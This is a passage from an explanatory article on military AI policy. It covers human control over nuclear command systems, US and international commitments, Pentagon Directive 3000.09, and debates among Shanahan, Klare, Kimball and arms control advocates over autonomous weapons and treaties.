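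The claim is partly defensible if "directly" refers only to software that helps choose or order a strike. Cotton's section was mainly about cybersecurity, and he promised a human "in the loop" for critical actions. But Shanahan's sentence covers NC3 systems as well as decision procedures, and software that guards an NC3 network is part of NC3. Such software could also do harm, for instance by blocking a genuine warning message it misclassified as an intrusion.

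The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* quotes an official who hoped that testing and oversight could reduce the risks of integrating AI "specifically in NC3 systems". In June 2026 Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity was continuing, though the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. By September the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as being integrated into nuclear systems. The publicly described examples are still modest, and none is close to a dead hand.

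### What governments have promised

Official policy statements are consistent with Shanahan's answer to the dead hand proposal. They differ on whether human control extends to the information behind a decision, which was his concern in 2025. The wording in this table comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Statement | What it keeps in human hands | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
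|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Much the same, with a human "in the loop" for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
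| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, in looser terms |

The statements on nuclear weapons use the phrase "in the loop", which Directive 3000.09 does not use for conventional weapons. In its written policy, the United States therefore promises more human involvement in a nuclear launch than in a conventional strike.

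The scope of the 2022 commitment may depend heavily on the word "informing". If labeling a satellite image counts as an action critical to informing the president, then a person has to be involved in the labeling, and the commitment addresses the case of the mistaken convoy. If only the final briefing counts, the commitment adds little. The 2026 report omits the words "all actions critical to", which makes the narrower reading easier. But the Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the earlier policy, and the words may have been cut only for brevity.

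In Section 1638, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in carrying out the president's orders, but did not ban any particular system.

The agreement between President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China was the first of these statements to include a U.S. rival, but it is not binding. Shanahan called the broader consensus an agreement "in principle rather than in practice". He noted that the 2022 working paper does not mention AI, and that the draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI had a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that the final version does not.

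Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, but it has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. The conference ended without consensus, according to *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026). As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, raises the further problem that these powers might be unable to check one another's compliance.

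The debate about automated launch has reopened on different grounds. Lowther and McGiffin had based their argument on speed. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) is about how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would carry out a threat of nuclear retaliation. A machine that launched automatically would remove the president's chance to back down, but also the chance to recognize a false alarm.

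## How arms control advocates responded

In his September 2019 talk at Georgetown, Shanahan also said, "I do not use the term, 'arms control' when it comes to AI," according to Breaking Defense. He found the term unhelpful because AI is "largely a commercial technology". He preferred, "at least as a starting point", to discuss international rules and norms, which do not bind the United States the way a treaty does.

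Arms control advocates rarely responded to him by name. Most argued against the policy he defended, and the few who quoted him did so mainly because they agreed with his remarks on nuclear weapons.

### Norms or a treaty

Shanahan's quoted remarks do not explain why commercial technology would be harder to control, but the reason is probably that it is harder to inspect. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they learn much less from looking at a drone, because software that recognizes trucks for a delivery company can also recognize them for a weapon, and an update could remove the need for an operator's approval. A country that obeyed a treaty might not discover a rival's cheating until a war. Governments can agree on norms sooner than on a treaty, and with less trust.

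Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, proposes a treaty prohibiting weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal if people kept meaningful control over them. The treaty would not regulate AI as such, so companies could go on selling image-recognition software, just as they sell chlorine even though the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its use as a weapon. Shanahan's objection therefore doesn't rule out a ban on particular uses of AI, but it does raise a real difficulty in detecting violations.

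The campaigners' best argument is moral. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that co-founded the campaign, made it at a UN meeting in May 2025. ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) argues that accuracy is not enough to justify killing. Before an attack that may harm civilians, someone has to judge whether the military gain is worth the harm. Human lives and the duties people owe each other have no natural numerical value, so any figure a programmer assigns to them is arbitrary. Designing a weapon to target people means authorizing their deaths in advance, without a moral judgment about each person.

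Shanahan had based his case for AI in combat on the terrible mistakes people make. ICRAC would object even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes. This objection may not persuade readers who care mostly about how many civilians die. A commander who orders an artillery barrage also authorizes deaths without knowing exactly who is in the target area.

Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, had a more practical worry. *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (Freedberg, 2019) describes the danger of tiny drones, built by the thousands or millions, that each carry three grams of explosive and can recognize a face. Russell told Freedberg that large swarms of robotic tanks did not trouble him much. If people can make such drones from cheap commercial parts, the commercial nature of AI is a reason for stronger rules, but also a reason to expect that some people will break them.

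The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, calls for binding rules requiring any autonomous weapon to shut down automatically if it loses radio contact with its controllers. The radar-hunting munition described earlier would be illegal under these rules because it has no data link. Military planners could reply that an enemy could then disable autonomous weapons just by jamming their radios, and that the ability to work through jamming is one of the main reasons to want autonomy.

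Some specialists sought a compromise. Horowitz and Kahn (2021) cited the report of Shanahan's Georgetown talk in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They recommended confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to avoid accidents and misunderstandings without necessarily giving up weapons. One example is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea. This approach is close to Shanahan's. Horowitz later oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

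The American government has continued to side with Shanahan. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which Human Rights Watch says won little support. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

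Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. on the final Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The members agreed to continue talks until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while campaigners called the mandate watered-down.

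A treaty is hard to get, but norms have not done well either. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, says that diplomacy on the American-led voluntary declaration on military AI has stalled under the second Trump administration. He considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them. The president's June 2026 order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days shows how quickly that can happen.

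### The directive's record

The JAIC's leaders answered worries about killer robots by pointing to Directive 3000.09. Shanahan did so at the March 2019 Senate hearing. Six days earlier, when the directive was more than six years old, Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) quoted a department spokesperson saying that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic repeated the quotation in their 2023 review of the directive. The review also cites the Congressional Research Service, which wrote in a report updated in November 2022 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the process. When the Pentagon briefed civil society groups in January 2023, an official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive but would not comment on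 individual systems.

The congressional report's explanation is that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons and so had nothing to review. But the record would look the same if program offices had classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous. In early 2019 the Army surprised even the JAIC by announcing ATLAS, an AI system to help gunners in armored vehicles find targets. A gunner would still fire, but Russell argued that the system could all too easily replace the gunner. Horowitz told Defense One (2019) that even under the directive, it was unclear what would count as an autonomous weapon.

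Human Rights Watch also complains that neither version of the directive explains what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The department has good reason to set different standards for different weapons, because a ship's crew facing dozens of incoming missiles has no time to approve each interception, whereas a drone crew that has watched a house for hours can approve a strike. But this does not explain why the department has not published any standards.

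Human Rights Watch is concerned that officials could waive senior review for urgent military need, even for a weapon that targets people. Urgent needs arise mostly in wartime, when the pressure to field an unready weapon is greatest. The Pentagon's defenders can reply that a legal review remains mandatory, as Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* noted.

In March 2019 the department did not claim that the directive requires a human in the loop. Its spokesperson advised Breaking Defense not to write that the department had set requirements "using that term".

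Human Rights Watch objects that the 2023 revision removed a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That phrase was about an enemy taking over a weapon, so removing it does not change how much control the weapon's own operators must have. Still, the official at the briefing said the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", a distinction that diplomats were arguing over.

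The change to the definition of "unintended engagement" matters more. The term used to cover force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target, and now covers only force used "against" them. On a plain reading, a strike that hits the right target but also wrecks a nearby water plant no longer counts. The official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. The law of war still limits such damage.

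### What a human in the loop leaves out

*‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020), published in April 2020 in the Arms Control Association's journal, *Arms Control Today*, was the most direct reply to Shanahan's nuclear remarks. Klare approvingly quotes Shanahan's rejection of an American dead hand and, near the end, cites his warning about immature technology. Klare does not mention Shanahan's dislike of the term "arms control", which Shanahan expressed in the same talk.

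Klare disagreed with the wider Pentagon's plans. He expected people to keep the final authority to launch, but thought machines would largely assess the enemy's intentions and narrow the possible responses. A president might then choose from a short list without knowing which options the software had left out.

He also doubted that the military could keep AI in conventional command systems away from nuclear ones. The JAIC was helping to automate conventional command, and the Pentagon was building a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to pass data among all the services. Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that this network and NC3 were "intertwined", though he added that some nuclear elements would have to stay separate. Given the overlap Hyten described, it was little comfort that the JAIC had no part in modernizing NC3.

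Klare's article relies heavily on the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged the report a false alarm. Klare wrote that machines are incapable of such doubts. That claim is too strong because software can report how uncertain it is, though the lack of real cases makes that estimate hard to trust too.

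People may also fail to act as Petrov did. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had been none. Horowitz told Field that "the Petrov of the future" might not use his judgment, or might not exist. If presidents and generals behave like those pilots, their promises to think for themselves are a weak safeguard, even when sincere.

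In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) concluded that governments should stop relying on the presence of a person and instead limit the probability of an accidental launch. They borrowed the event tree from the regulation of nuclear power plants. It starts with a fault, such as an AI system reporting a nonexistent missile, and assigns a probability to the failure of each safeguard that follows.

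Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a report occurs once in ten years, that other systems fail to correct it one time in 1,000, and that officers then miss the error one time in 100. The annual risk of an accidental launch by this route is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Saltini and Pan suggest one in ten million as a possible limit for all routes combined. If officers came to trust the screen and missed half of the errors, the risk would be 50 times higher, even though a human would still be in the loop.

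Nobody has good data for these probabilities, especially the human ones, which weakens the method. Saltini and Pan accept that the calculation may prove impossible, but argue that finding this out would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

Klare and Liang proposed that governments separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorize a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This would stop a software fault from directly causing a launch order, but it would not help if the person believed a false warning.

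AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that political leaders are too confident in themselves to hand over the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. It argues that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share that power, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

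This is a convincing reason not to expect a dead hand. It is a weaker answer to Klare, because even a very self-confident president cannot see a missile launch and has to rely on what others report. The commentary warns that AI errors and deception could lead people to misjudge a crisis, so it is closer to the advocates' position than its title suggests.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* offers a better counterargument by comparing AI with the system a president has now. A president who had only minutes and wanted to spare certain targets could get few new options from that system. AI might work out alternatives and estimate the civilian harm from each. Kimball would forbid this use because he wants no AI-assisted software selecting nuclear targets. The disagreement is partly about whether better options would help a president show restraint or make it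 easier to use nuclear weapons at all, and no past crisis can settle it.

### Shanahan and the Arms Control Association

In September 2025, *Arms Control Today* published an article by Shanahan on AI and nuclear command. His main worry was that AI could distort the information behind a decision even with a person in charge. Klare had raised a similar concern in the same journal five years earlier. In a July 2026 speech to a gathering of Nobel laureates in Italy, Kimball quoted Shanahan's warning about "false confidence." He also repeated Shanahan's criticism of language models, attributing it to "many experts" in the speech and to Shanahan in a note.

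Shanahan had also shifted his position by 2025, when he listed "arms control dialogues" among the places where governments could discuss AI and nuclear weapons. He warned that without agreements or established norms, states would become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command. He doubted that formal agreements would come soon, but he did not object to them. The shift may not be a full change of mind, since in 2019 he was speaking about AI in general, and nuclear command is a much narrower subject that involves few countries.

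Shanahan and Kimball now agree that only people should decide to launch nuclear weapons, that a person's presence is not enough to make the decision safe, and that the danger extends to conventional systems. Shanahan wants governments to study the risks while AI adoption continues and to prohibit particular uses if the studies show a need, but Kimball wants enforceable prohibitions now. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) also calls for independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, which would let outsiders check whether promises are kept.

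Kimball and Shanahan also differ over deterrence. Both fear that AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles to attack, but Kimball wants nuclear states to stop depending on deterrence, starting by moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. They remain further apart on conventional weapons. Kimball supports binding rules on human oversight of all autonomous weapons, while Shanahan's objection in 2026 was to using today's language models in them.
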